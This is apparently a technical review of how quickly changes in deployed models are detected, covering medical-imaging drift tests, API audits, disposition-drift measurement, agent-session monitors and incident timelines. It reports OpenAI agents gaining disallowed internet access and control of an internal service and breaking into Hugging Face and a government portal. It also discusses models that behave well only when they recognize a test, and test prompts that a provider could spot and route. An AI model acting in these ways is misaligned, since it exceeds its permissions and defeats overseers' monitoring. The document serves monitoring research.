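In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tested drift detection on 239,235 chest X-rays that a Canadian hospital system took between 2016 and 2020. A test on images and predictions together, with 500 X-rays per window, detected the change that came with COVID-19 in March 2020, but only after a delay. The classifier's AUC, averaged over fourteen findings, hardly changed, so the drift may have done no harm. However, the labels came from an algorithm that extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues point out that drift can distort such labels too.

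They then created drift of a known size by replacing part of a window of 4,000 images with images from one group of patients. The test detected the change when additional patients aged 18 to 35 made up 5% of the window. The share had to reach 30% for patients over 65 and 40% for men. With only 500 images, the test didn't detect additional men at any level up to 50%. A hospital that takes 50 chest X-rays a day would need 80 days to collect 4,000, only 10 days less than waiting 90 days for outcomes. The tests used the 5% significance level with no correction for repeated testing, so an operator would get a false alarm in about one of every twenty tests on unchanged data.

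The exception is a model that checks the position of feeding tubes on X-rays. In *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support*, a drift test flagged images from another equipment manufacturer, from younger or older patients, and from the emergency department, and the model's AUC fell in every case. These changes were sudden and affected all the new images. An input test may be useful when a hospital replaces its scanners, but much less useful when its mix of patients shifts slowly.

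### Estimating errors without labels

Many classifiers attach a confidence to each prediction, and an operator can use it in place of the missing label. This requires the model to be *calibrated*, so that predictions made with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. A calibrated model need not be accurate, as *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) notes, but its confidence shows how often it is wrong. If cᵢ is the confidence of prediction *i*, the estimated error rate is

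$$\hat R=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-c_i)$$

A hundred predictions with an average confidence of 90% should contain about ten errors. If harder cases arrive and the average confidence falls to 80%, the expected number of errors rises to about twenty, perhaps months before any outcome is known.

Calibration is hard to maintain. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) applied a CUSUM chart to an image classifier's confidence scores. With the raw scores, the chart's cumulative sum climbed rapidly even when the training data had included every type of object, because neural networks are not well calibrated by default. With recalibrated scores, it did not. Checking calibration requires labels, so the chart can't be updated until they arrive. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) notes that a calibrated model often loses its calibration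 when the mix of inputs changes.

A change in the correct answers causes a worse failure. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 5% chance of default, and a recession raises the true chance to 10%. The estimate stays at 50 defaults, but the real number rises to about 100. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) reports that confidence-based estimates are typically too optimistic after such a change, and calls the problem circular because the method is least reliable when monitoring matters most. It also describes PRODEM, a system for credit card fraud that trains a second model to predict how much performance has dropped from features the operator can observe. PRODEM works at monthly resolution, so a fault could go unnoticed for several weeks even if every estimate were right.

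*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) also trains a second model, but this one predicts the main model's error on each input. The predictions can be quite poor, because the method only needs to separate inputs with large errors from the rest, and it uses labelled reference data to choose the threshold. Suppose the second model flags 10% of reference inputs, and labels show that 2% of all reference inputs were flagged wrongly. If it flags 18% of inputs after release, then at least 16% have large errors, provided that false flags still make up no more than 2% of inputs. If a new scanner produces images that look difficult but that the main model handles well, false flags increase and the operator may get a false alarm.

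Amoukou and colleagues tested this on thousands of artificial shifts in four datasets, including house prices and credit applications. They withheld most examples of one group from training and gradually brought them back. The method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler method, which tracks the average predicted error, detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. The second models explained only about 10% to 26% of the variation in the errors.

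Real shifts were harder to detect. Amoukou and colleagues trained a model for each US state on 2014 census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied it to other states and later years. The shift started at observation 3,300, and their method raised its alarm at observation 3,727 on average, a latency of about 430 observations. Only 1.9% of its alarms were false, but it detected 48% of the harmful shifts, compared with 1% for the simpler method. It may have missed so many partly because the researchers counted any increase in error as harmful.

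*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces D3M, a method that uses disagreement instead of predicted error. D3M draws many versions of the model's last layer that are all plausible given the training data. For each batch of inputs, it finds the version that disagrees most often with the deployed model, and it raises an alarm if this disagreement is higher than in 90% of batches from the reference period. The versions tend to agree on familiar inputs and disagree on inputs where the training data leave the answer uncertain.

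The table gives the share of batches of 50 inputs in which each method detected a shift that had made a model worse. All the tests used the 10% level, so they should give a false alarm on about one unchanged batch in ten.

| Method | What it compares | Heart disease records | New photographs (CIFAR-10.1) | Tissue slides from another hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-kernel MMD | Inputs | 27% | 5% | 69% |
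| Classifier two-sample test | Inputs | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| H-divergence | Inputs | 37% | 4% | 23% |
| Black-box shift detection | Predictions | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| Detectron | Disagreement | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | Disagreement | 69% | 74% | 99% |

On the photographs, all three input tests raised an alarm less often than the 10% expected by chance. The two disagreement methods did well on all three datasets, though D3M's result on heart disease had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between runs. Detectron needs access to the original training data after release, and a hospital may not be allowed to keep that data.

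Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on hospital records, where the model predicted whether a patient would die within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 performed almost as well in later years, and D3M gave few false alarms compared with the other methods. When they trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and then added older ones, its performance clearly fell and every method detected the change. Still, at a 10% false-alarm rate per batch, a hospital testing one batch a day would get a false alarm every ten days on average.

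None of these methods would detect the recession, because confidence, predicted error and disagreement all depend only on the inputs and the models.

### Paying for a few early labels

An operator can often pay to have some cases labeled early instead of waiting for every outcome. Suppose a hospital's model reads 400 X-rays a day, and outcomes reveal the correct diagnoses after 90 days. The model's error rate rises from 5% to 10%, and the hospital accepts one false alarm per 1,000 days. If a radiologist checks a random 20 X-rays a day and returns each result within two days, a CUSUM needs about 234 results to detect the rise, by the diffusion approximation. Sampling that many X-rays takes about 12 days, so the detection latency is about 14 days, including the radiologist's reading time.

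| Labels | Time to gather the evidence | Detection latency |
|---|---|---|
| All 400 outcomes a day, after 90 days | 1 day | 91 days |
| 5 expert labels a day, after 2 days | 34 days | 36 days |
| 20 expert labels a day, after 2 days | 12 days | 14 days |
| 100 expert labels a day, after 2 days | 3 days | 5 days |

The fault causes 20 additional errors a day, so checking 5% of the X-rays reduces the number of additional errors before the alarm from about 1,820 to 280. If radiologists wrongly mark 5% of the model's correct readings as errors, the latency with 20 labels a day rises from 14 days to about 21.

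The sample that experts label has to be random. If the radiologist checks only the X-rays about which the model is least confident, errors made with high confidence will go unnoticed. Some labels can't be obtained early, even from experts. A fraud investigator can call a customer today to check a transaction, but no expert can know whether a borrower will default next year. An underwriter can only say whether the model's decision looks reasonable, and might miss the effects of a recession just as the model does.

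Cheap machine labels can make expert labels go further. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* combines them in an estimate that, in its simplest form, is

$$\hat R=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde e_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(e_i-\tilde e_i)$$

where ẽ is an error according to the machine label and *e* an error according to the expert. The first term uses the N inputs with only a machine label, and the second corrects it with the *n* inputs that have both. If the machine finds errors in 6% of 1,500 inputs, and in 7 of another 100 where experts find 9, the estimate is 8%.

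In one experiment, an image classifier received increasingly noisy pictures, and its average error passed the permitted limit at step 600. Each step supplied one true label and 15 unlabelled pictures. The method that combined true labels with machine labels raised the alarm at about step 760, compared with about 800 for true labels alone, reducing the latency from about 200 steps to about 160. A method that used no new labels never raised an alarm. The guarantee against false alarms was loose, allowing up to a 25% chance of one over the life of an unchanged system. Giving machine labels weight also widens the range of values the estimate can take, which loosens the statistical limits. The alarm therefore comes sooner only if the machine labels match the true errors closely enough to make up for this.

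Input tests can help decide when to label more cases. Kore and colleagues suggest using a drift alarm to trigger labelling, which is more expensive. The hospital in the example could check five X-rays a day and increase that to 100 after an alarm. It would still need to check five on days without an alarm, because if the correct answers changed but the inputs did not, the alarm would go off only by chance.

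## How fast can a change in a language model be detected in experiments?

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put the same questions to the March 2023 and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. One of the eight tasks was to say whether a number was prime, and it used 500 primes and 500 composite numbers. Between March and June, GPT-4's accuracy on this task fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

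Much of GPT-4's drop came from a change in how it answered. The prompt included an instruction to think step by step. The March version followed it, and its replies averaged 638 characters. The June version usually gave only the answer, and its replies averaged 3.9 characters. Without the instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, a drop of 8.6 points instead of 32.9. The June version also called 98.7% of the numbers composite. A program that always answers "composite" would score 50% on this test, so the June score is weak evidence of whether the model could still do the arithmetic.

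In March, GPT-3.5 tended to answer "No" first and then reason its way to the correct conclusion that the number was prime, which Chen and colleagues scored as a wrong answer. In the coding task, they counted only replies that ran exactly as written, and both models made more formatting mistakes in June. A business whose software reads the replies automatically would have to treat such a change as a fault, but it isn't evidence that the model had become less able.

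Changes this large are easy to detect. About 28 questions per version would detect a fall from 84% to 51% four times out of five, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. With all 1,000 questions, the test would detect a fall of about five percentage points or more at least as reliably. The average length of the replies would have revealed the change after the first few replies.

### From a single test to a latency

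Chen and colleagues compared two versions and did not measure latency. Most later experiments also report only how often a single test detects a change (its *power*, β) and how often it gives a false alarm (its level, α). An operator can convert these into a latency by deciding how often to repeat the test. If it runs every T days, a change begins on average T/2 days before the next run, and detection takes 1/β runs on average. If the runs are independent,

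$$\text{latency}\approx T\left(\frac{1}{\beta}-\frac{1}{2}\right),\qquad \text{false-alarm interval}=\frac{T}{\alpha}$$

A weekly test with 80% power and a 5% significance level has an average latency of about five days and gives a false alarm every 20 weeks on average. Running the test daily cuts the latency to 18 hours but increases false alarms to one every 20 days.

### Comparing samples of text

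A set of questions with known answers covers only what somebody thought to ask. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, instead compare the whole range of texts that a model produces for a prompt. The auditor picks 25 prompts, each a random 100-character passage from Wikipedia that the model has to continue. The auditor then collects 250 continuations of up to 50 tokens from the API and another 250 from a reference, which can be the model's published weights or the same API at an earlier date. The test measures the difference between the two samples with the maximum mean discrepancy, which the tests on X-rays also used. Here the similarity of two continuations of the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token:

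$$k(y,y')=\sum_{i}\mathbf 1\{y_i=y'_i\}$$

For example, "The bank was founded in" and "The bank is based in" agree at three of five positions, if each word is one token. The auditor then works out how often two samples from the reference alone would differ by as much, and raises an alarm if this happens less than 5% of the time.

In simulations with five models, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantization and watermarking (adding a statistical pattern that lets a provider recognize its own texts). At that power, a daily test would have a latency of about 19 hours. The test was much weaker when the only change was from full precision to 16-bit numbers. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, or 42 training steps. This held even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia, so an auditor may not need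 to guess the subject of a fine-tune.

Gao and colleagues also tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. If all 31 had matched Meta's weights, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would have flagged one or two, so most of the 11 probably did differ. Some were further from Meta's weights than a different model would have been.

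The same kind of test performed far worse in another study, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025). The test's power against quantization of smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, the rate expected by chance. The discrepancy between two copies of the same model could also be quite large, even at a reputable provider. An auditor should therefore measure the test's power on the model and prompts in question before trusting a result of "no change".

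A provider can also blur the signal by using the cheaper model for only some requests. If a share *q* of the replies comes from a substitute R and the rest from the genuine model P, the average reply moves only a share *q* of the way towards R. Because the discrepancy is a squared distance,

$$\text{MMD}^2\big(P,\,(1-q)P+qR\big)=q^2\,\text{MMD}^2(P,R)$$

If a provider uses a substitute model for only one request in ten, the signal is a hundredth as strong as when it does so for every request, and the auditor needs about 25,000 continuations instead of 250. An honest provider can weaken the signal in the same way through a staged rollout or a fault on a few servers. For a fault that affects 0.8% of requests, as Anthropic's routing fault did at first, the auditor would need about four million continuations.

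Test prompts can also be too easy to recognize. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that a dishonest provider could spot specially constructed queries and send them to the model it claims to serve, while sending customers' queries to a different one. Prompts that resemble ordinary use are harder to spot.

### Reading the probabilities

Some APIs return the log probability of each token, which contains much more information than the text alone. Suppose a model gives a certain word a probability of 60%, and an update raises this to 60.5%. An auditor who sees only which word the model picks would need about 150,000 replies from each version to detect the difference with 80% power. The update raises the word's log probability by 0.0083. If the log probability varies between identical requests with a standard deviation of 0.005, an auditor who can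 see it needs only six requests to each version.

The same request to the same model does not always return the same probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) account for this by averaging each token's log probability over repeated requests, each for a single token of output. A simple statistical test on these averages detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of existing methods.

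Cheaper tests can be run more often. If that ratio held for an audit that costs one dollar a day, the same dollar would pay for about a thousand tests a day, or one every 86 seconds. But at the 5% significance level, a thousand tests would give an average of 50 false alarms a day. To average only one false alarm every 1,000 days, the auditor would have to lower the level to one in a million.

A method this sensitive also raises alarms for changes that no user would notice, so it might work best as a trigger for a longer test of whether behaviour has got worse. An auditor can't use it if the provider does not return probabilities.

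### Checking for a substituted model

Companies that resell access to models have a motive to secretly swap an expensive model for a cheap one. *KBF* (2026) describes an audit for such swaps that uses the limits of a model's knowledge as a fingerprint. The audit requires access to both the official API and the reseller's, and its questions are harmless and can be replaced with new ones. In a test on 16 commercial endpoints from eight model families, it detected all 155 substitutions that would save a reseller money and raised no alarm in 16 comparisons of a model with itself.

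Sixteen comparisons are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A test with a 17% false-alarm rate would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in 16 comparisons. In weekly audits, that test would raise a false alarm about every six weeks.

Replacing one model with another is also among the easiest changes to detect. Gao and colleagues used a harder version of their test, which compares characters instead of tokens, and still detected every swap between models from different families and about three-quarters of those they tried within the Llama family.

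### Measuring a change in disposition

The methods for comparing texts and probabilities can show that a model has changed, but not whether it has become more dangerous. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* measures three safety-related behaviours. Thirty questions test whether the model declines power or resources beyond what its task needs, and another thirty test whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each question has six wordings, giving 180 prompts for each of these two behaviours. For the third, 35 prompts make harmful requests that the model should refuse. Another language model labels every reply, and drift is the change in the percentage of good replies.

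The instrument's most useful feature is a test on a model that has not changed. Every version answered every prompt twice, and the two sets of answers should differ only by chance. The 95% interval for the difference wrongly excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases on the questions about self-interest, which is the 5% expected, in one case on accepting oversight, and in none on harmful requests. Two samples from the same model typically differed by about three percentage points, so an operator without this test could mistake a three-point fall for drift.

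The smallest drift that the instrument detects with 80% power at the 5% level is 2.8 standard errors. On self-interest, this was about three points for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can reason before it answers. It was 6.5 to 8 points for the same model with reasoning switched off and 8 to 11 points for Llama 3.1 8B, because answers varied more in both cases. On harmful requests, the smallest detectable drift was 11 to 23 points. Halving the smallest detectable drift takes four times as many questions. A better judge would hardly help, since the judge's inconsistency caused only 2% to 16% of the variation on self-interest. Detecting changes in rare behaviour takes far larger samples. Telling a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%, for example, takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version.

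The study fine-tuned both models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers to create drift of a known strength. The table shows how far the percentage of good replies on self-interest fell below that of a model fine-tuned only on correct answers.

| Harmful share of the training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | 4.7 points | not tested |
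| 50% | 0.9 points | 15.0 points | not tested |
| 75% | 1.2 points | 30.4 points | 18.6 points |
| 90% | 8.7 points | 36.1 points | 26.5 points |
| 100% | 12.1 points | 42.9 points | 30.6 points |

With reasoning on, the test found nothing until 90% of the training answers were harmful, although the same weights had already drifted by 30 points at 75% when tested with reasoning off. Allowing as few as 256 tokens of reasoning, which often cut the model off before it had finished, removed about four-fifths of that drift from the answers. The reasoning at 75% was about as well aligned as the answers, so the model does not seem to have been concealing bad intentions.

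An operator who lowers the default amount of reasoning to save money could therefore expose a change that has been in the weights for months. If drift is defined as a change in behaviour, it would begin on the day the setting changed. Until then, the model would have passed a test run only with full reasoning.

Averaging over different behaviours also hid the change. In a preliminary run, an overall score for seven behaviours fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while the score for self-interest alone fell by about 18 points. Averaging over all traffic hides a fault in one slice of it in the same way.

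Someone with access to the weights can also measure the drift inside the model. In Qwen, an internal measure of power-seeking rose steadily with the share of harmful answers in the fine-tuning data, and reached 71% of its full shift when that share was 75%. But fine-tuning on correct advice also shifted the measure, by about twice as much as the harmful answers then added, without making the model's behaviour on self-interest worse. The measure is sensitive to change, but an operator who used it alone would get many alarms over harmless updates.

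These figures come from two small models changed by fine-tuning, not by a provider's updates. Readings of the unmodified model also varied by up to about three points between server instances, which is as large as the smallest drift the instrument can detect under its best conditions. Two judge models rated the prompts 6 out of 7 for how likely they were to come from a test, so a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test would pass. How test-like a question looked did not predict how much the answers drifted, which gives some reassurance about accidental drift but none about deliberate concealment.

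### A decline that starts before the reference period

Some changes happen within a single conversation. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) tested whether a monitor could detect them without seeing the correct answers. In the first experiment, three models attempted 48 mathematical problems that a user revealed piece by piece. GPT-4o-mini solved 90% of the problems when it saw only the user's messages, but 69% when it could also see its own earlier replies.

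He then arranged completed sessions into a stream that switched from the better condition to the worse one, and ran standard drift detectors on measures such as how consistent the replies were. With thresholds set to allow false alarms in 5% of streams without a switch, the best detector found 6.7% of the switches, which is hardly better than chance.

The second experiment used 100-turn conversations in which the model had to track information such as the stock in several warehouses. Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even when the questions did not get harder. The model's replies gave little warning of this drop. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, its repeated replies to the same question became more alike, and their similarity score rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This can happen because a model with the wrong stock level in its context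 can still reason from it consistently.

A detector needs a reference period in which the system works normally, and these conversations had none. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 61% in turns 1 to 5, 25% in turns 6 to 20 and 9% after that. A detector that treats the first 20 turns as normal would take 34% as the usual accuracy, so it would have to detect a fall to 9% from 34% rather than from 61%. If the reference period were turns 21 to 40, behaviour during and after it would be practically the same, so the divergence would be close to zero and Lorden's bound on the latency would grow towards infinity.

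The decline also makes the thresholds unreliable. Şenol set them on conversations of constant difficulty, where any alarm was supposed to be false, but accuracy collapsed in those conversations too. For a detector that measured accuracy directly, most configurations had no threshold that kept false alarms down to 5%.

An operator therefore needs another reference, and could get one by asking the same question again without the history, or with a verified summary of the current state, and comparing the answers. In the experiment, accuracy stayed at 65% to 71% after turn 20 when the model was given a verified summary. Şenol recommends such comparisons but has not yet tested a detector that compares the answers. He did test a measure of how far a model's readiness to answer fell behind that of a copy without the history, but it showed the failure only after it had begun.

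With the verified summary in place, accuracy no longer collapsed, so Şenol could test whether detectors responded when he made the questions harder. CUSUM on accuracy, with rules developed on GPT-4o-mini, detected the change within 33 turns in 6 of 18 conversations with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. It missed changes partly because it averaged over 20 turns and then ignored the first 20 averages, so it could not raise an alarm before turn 40, although some changes came at turn 34. A version without this delay, which Şenol built after seeing the data, detected 13 to 15 of 18 changes for each model. He set its threshold on GPT-4o-mini, where it gave no false alarms in 12 unchanged conversations. The same threshold gave 3 false alarms in 12 unchanged conversations with Llama-3 70B.

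A single conversation also contains too little evidence. Suppose a monitor averages correct and incorrect answers over the last W turns of *m* conversations. If accuracy falls from p₀ to p₁, the smallest fall it can detect with power β at level α is

$$\delta=\frac{z_{1-\alpha}\,\sigma_0+z_{\beta}\,\sigma_1}{\sqrt{mW}}$$

where *z* is a quantile of the normal distribution and σᵢ² = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). With a starting accuracy of 80%, a window of 20 turns, 80% power and a 5% level, this is 24 points for one conversation, 10 for six and 5 for eighteen. If the monitor checks at each of 67 turns and corrects for this, the limits rise to 38, 15 and 9 points.

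In simulations of the actual detectors, a single conversation was enough to detect only a fall of about 50 points or more, while the planted changes were 10 to 30 points. Pooling six conversations lowered the limit to 20 points, and pooling eighteen lowered it to 10. However, a monitor that pools conversations can show only that conversations in general get worse after turn 34, not that a particular user is getting wrong answers.

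### Warnings within an agent's session

An agent's session can also go wrong gradually. It might read customer records, save them to a file and email the file to someone, with each step looking reasonable by itself. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, try to predict such a violation before it happens. After each step, their monitor records the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. Fixed rules turn these into one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". From 285 training sessions, they estimated a matrix P of the probabilities of moving from one level to another, separately for four kinds of task. The chance that an agent at level *i* will commit a violation within *h* steps is then

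$$\left[P^{h}\right]_{i,\text{violated}}$$

and the monitor raises an alarm when this passes a threshold. In communication tasks, an agent at the second-lowest level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the chance was below 5% from any level.

The monitor flagged 36 of the 38 test sessions with a violation (94.7%) and 4 of the 34 without one (11.8%). It gave 3.7 steps of warning on average. A language model that judged each step separately flagged 52.6% of the sessions with a violation and 38.2% of those without one. Because there were so few sessions, the monitor's 95% intervals are wide, at 83% to 99% for detection and 5% to 27% for false positives.

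The kind of task may explain nearly all of this success. Of the 186 violations in the study's 357 sessions, 180 occurred in communication and data-handling tasks. A rule that flagged every session of these two kinds before the first step would catch 97% of violations and wrongly flag 12% of sessions without a violation. Unlike this rule, the monitor shows when in a session the risk rises, but the experiment does not establish that it can separate good sessions from bad ones within the same kind of task. The labels are also crude, because sending an email after reading sensitive data counts as a violation even if the agent had removed everything sensitive from the text.

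He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, compare the session so far with the task that the user authorized. For each step, a language model fills in a structured description, and fixed formulas turn this into three scores for how far the agent has strayed from its role, its goal and the available evidence. The formulas combine these into a deviation *u* and add it up over time:

$$s_t=\gamma\,s_{t-1}+u_t$$

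This method resembles CUSUM, but it discounts older evidence at a constant rate γ. In a preliminary experiment on agents that misused ordinary system tools, the best measure of individual steps reached an AUC of 0.73, while scores for role, goal and evidence across the whole session reached AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99.

The main test used 248 sessions, averaging 7.9 steps, covering desktop work, financial analysis and querying clinical records. In 81 of them, the agent started normally and then departed from its task at a known step. With the two larger judge models, the monitor's F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, was above 93% in all three fields. It left at least 95.8% of harmless sessions unflagged. There were only 80 harmless sessions across the three fields, so in one of them a single false alarm lowers this percentage by about four points.

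In another 87 sessions, the agent looked consistent throughout but relied on weak evidence, left part of the task undone or carried on after finishing. The monitor's median F1 on these sessions was only 18.2%, with a range of 0% to 98.4%. It did best in desktop work, where a visible result shows when the task is complete. In financial analysis and clinical queries, careful checking looks much like pointless checking. He et al. argue that no threshold can fix this, because the record doesn't contain the evidence needed.

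A warning of 3.7 steps measures how early a monitor can stop one session, not how quickly it can detect a change in a deployed system. Stopping a session early could prevent harm even if the system has never changed. Xie distinguishes whether an answer is good from whether the system's behaviour has changed, and answering the second question takes many sessions. Suppose an update doubles the share of sessions with a violation from 1% to 2%. A monitor with SAFETYDRIFT's detection and false-positive rates would flag 12.6% of sessions before the update and 13.5% after it. With one false alarm per million sessions, detecting this rise takes about 45,000 sessions by the first-order formula, compared with 3,530 for a monitor that makes no mistakes.

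### Planted changes and real ones

The methods differ in what they need as well as in what they can detect.

| Method | What it watches | Access needed | Amount of data | Smallest change found | Origin of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions (Chen and colleagues) | Correctness and length of answers | API | 1,000 questions per version for the prime test | Not measured; accuracy fell by 33 points | Real versions of a provider's model |
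| Text comparison (Gao and colleagues) | Tokens in sampled texts | API and a reference sample | 250 texts from each | 42 steps of fine-tuning | Planted, plus 31 real services |
| Probability tracking (Chauvin and colleagues) | Log probabilities of tokens | API that returns them | One output token per request | One step of fine-tuning | Planted |
| Substitution audit (*KBF*) | Limits of the model's knowledge | Official API and suspect API | A low-cost set of questions | One model replaced by another | Planted |
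| Disposition test (*A Calibrated Instrument*) | Labelled replies on safety | API and a fixed judge | 180 prompts, asked twice, per behaviour | About 3 points at best, 6.5 to 11 otherwise, on self-interest | Planted |
| Detectors within a conversation (Şenol) | Accuracy at each turn | Transcript and correct answers | 100 turns | About 50 points for one conversation, 10 for eighteen | Simulated |
| Session risk (Dhodapkar and Pishori) | Data read and tools used | Log of the agent's actions | One session, 8.3 steps on average | One violation | Arose in simulated tasks |
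| Session and task (He and colleagues) | Role, goal and evidence | Task and log of the agent's actions | One session, 7.9 steps on average | One departure from the task | Planted |

The entries for the smallest change are measured on different scales. One step of fine-tuning may not change any answer a user gets, while a three-point drop in acceptance of limits on power could matter a great deal.

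Nearly all of these experiments use planted changes because their onset and size are known. But a provider's update may combine new training, a new system prompt and new serving software, and its effects may not resemble those of a planted change such as 6,000 bad medical answers. The table also includes real changes made by providers, but those studies don't measure how long detection takes. Chen and colleagues knew which version they were testing, so they didn't have to detect when the model changed. Gao and colleagues found 11 services that differed from the published weights, but none of these detections has a latency because an outsider cannot tell whether each service had differed from its first day or changed later.

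## How long have real changes gone unnoticed?

To work out how long a real change went unnoticed, an outsider needs dates that usually only the operator can supply. Enough dates are available for five episodes from 2025 and 2026. Three involved products that people were already using: a group of serving faults at Anthropic in August 2025, OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025, and the decline of Claude Code in spring 2026. In the other two, OpenAI's agents entered the computer systems of Hugging Face and the Australian government in summer 2026. Those agents had no customers because they were running in research, training or evaluation, and a break-in is a single event rather than a lasting change. Detection latency and response time still apply, because somebody had to notice the behaviour and stop it.

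The dates in the table come from the operators, except for the Australian onset date, which came from the country's prime minister. The last two columns are calculated from those dates. "Late August" is treated as 21 to 31 August. Where the operator published no date for the alarm, the table gives only the total time from onset to containment.

| Change | Onset | First to notice | Alarm | Containment | Latency (arithmetic) | Response time (arithmetic) |
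|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: misrouted requests | 5 August 2025 | Users, early August | Investigation opened in late August | Fix deployed 4 September | 16–26 days | 4–14 days |
| Claude: corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | Not published | Not published | 2 September | 8 days in total | – |
| Claude: wrong choice of tokens | 25 or 26 August 2025 | Anthropic (Haiku 3.5), users (Opus 3) | Not published | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | 9–10 and 17–18 days in total | – |
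| GPT-4o: sycophancy | 24 April 2025 | Unclear; user feedback came within days | 27 April at the latest | New system prompt 27 April, rollback complete about 29 April | At most 3 days | From 27 April: same day (prompt), 2 days (rollback) |
| Claude Code: less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | Users, soon afterwards | Investigation began in early March | 7 April | Days | About a month |
| Claude Code: discarded reasoning | 26 March 2026 | Users | Not published | 10 April | 15 days in total | – |
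| Claude Code: limit on reply length | 16 April 2026 | Anthropic, in wider tests | Not published | 20 April | 4 days in total | – |
| OpenAI agents: disallowed internet access | 26 May 2026 | OpenAI staff, about 26 May | The same observation | Service taken offline 5 July | About zero | 40 days |
| OpenAI agents: control of an internal service | 26 June 2026 | OpenAI's security tool | 27 June | Service taken offline 5 July | About 1 day | 8 days |
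| OpenAI agents: Hugging Face intrusion | 11 July 2026 | Hugging Face, by 16 July | Alert 19 July, link found 20 July | Runs stopped from 19 July | 9 days to the link | 5.5 hours from alert to first stop |
| OpenAI agents: Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | OpenAI, in a later review | Mid-August | Already past when found | About 8 weeks | – |

### A fault in 0.8% of requests

Anthropic's routing fault stayed small for 24 days. On 29 August, a change in how the company spread requests across its servers sent many more Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong machines. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Complaints spiked on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them to the change, which it regarded as standard.

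Before a release, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers try the system by hand, and deploys first to a small "canary" group. Some arithmetic suggests why a benchmark would miss this fault. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, the model normally gets 80% right, and misrouting halves its accuracy. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, eight questions go to the wrong servers and the model gets about three fewer right. Chance alone typically moves the score by about thirteen answers. If 16% are misrouted, the model gets 64 fewer right, which would stand out, but only in a test that went through the same routing as users' requests. The real loss may have been smaller than this, because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic has since decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

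A canary group has the same problem with small numbers, and this fault was also unevenly spread. Once a request had gone to a wrong server, its follow-ups tended to go there too, so some users got repeated bad replies while others saw nothing unusual. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message misrouted. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI. A trial of a new version also cannot show the effect of later changes, and a later change made this fault twenty times as common.

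Two more faults began on 25 and 26 August, before anyone had found the first. One made some models insert Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. It lasted eight days, although a simple program can detect it, and Anthropic has since added such a test. The other sometimes made a model drop the most probable next token. Anthropic had seen this symptom in December 2024 and added a workaround, which it removed in August because it believed it had fixed the cause. The defect was therefore at least eight months old, although the model's behaviour changed only when Anthropic removed the workaround. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the symptoms depended on whether debugging tools were on.

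Three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints looked like random variation. The company's privacy controls also restricted which conversations its engineers could read.

The end of the episode is less definite than it appears in the table. Anthropic deployed the routing fix on 4 September, but the rollout was complete on its own platform and Vertex AI by 16 September, and on Bedrock by 18 September, 44 days after onset. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the third fault from 26 August to 5 September, which is one day later than the end date in the postmortem for Haiku 3.5. One day hardly matters when the latency is three weeks, but it would matter for an operator that claimed to detect faults within hours.

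### A change that reached everyone at once

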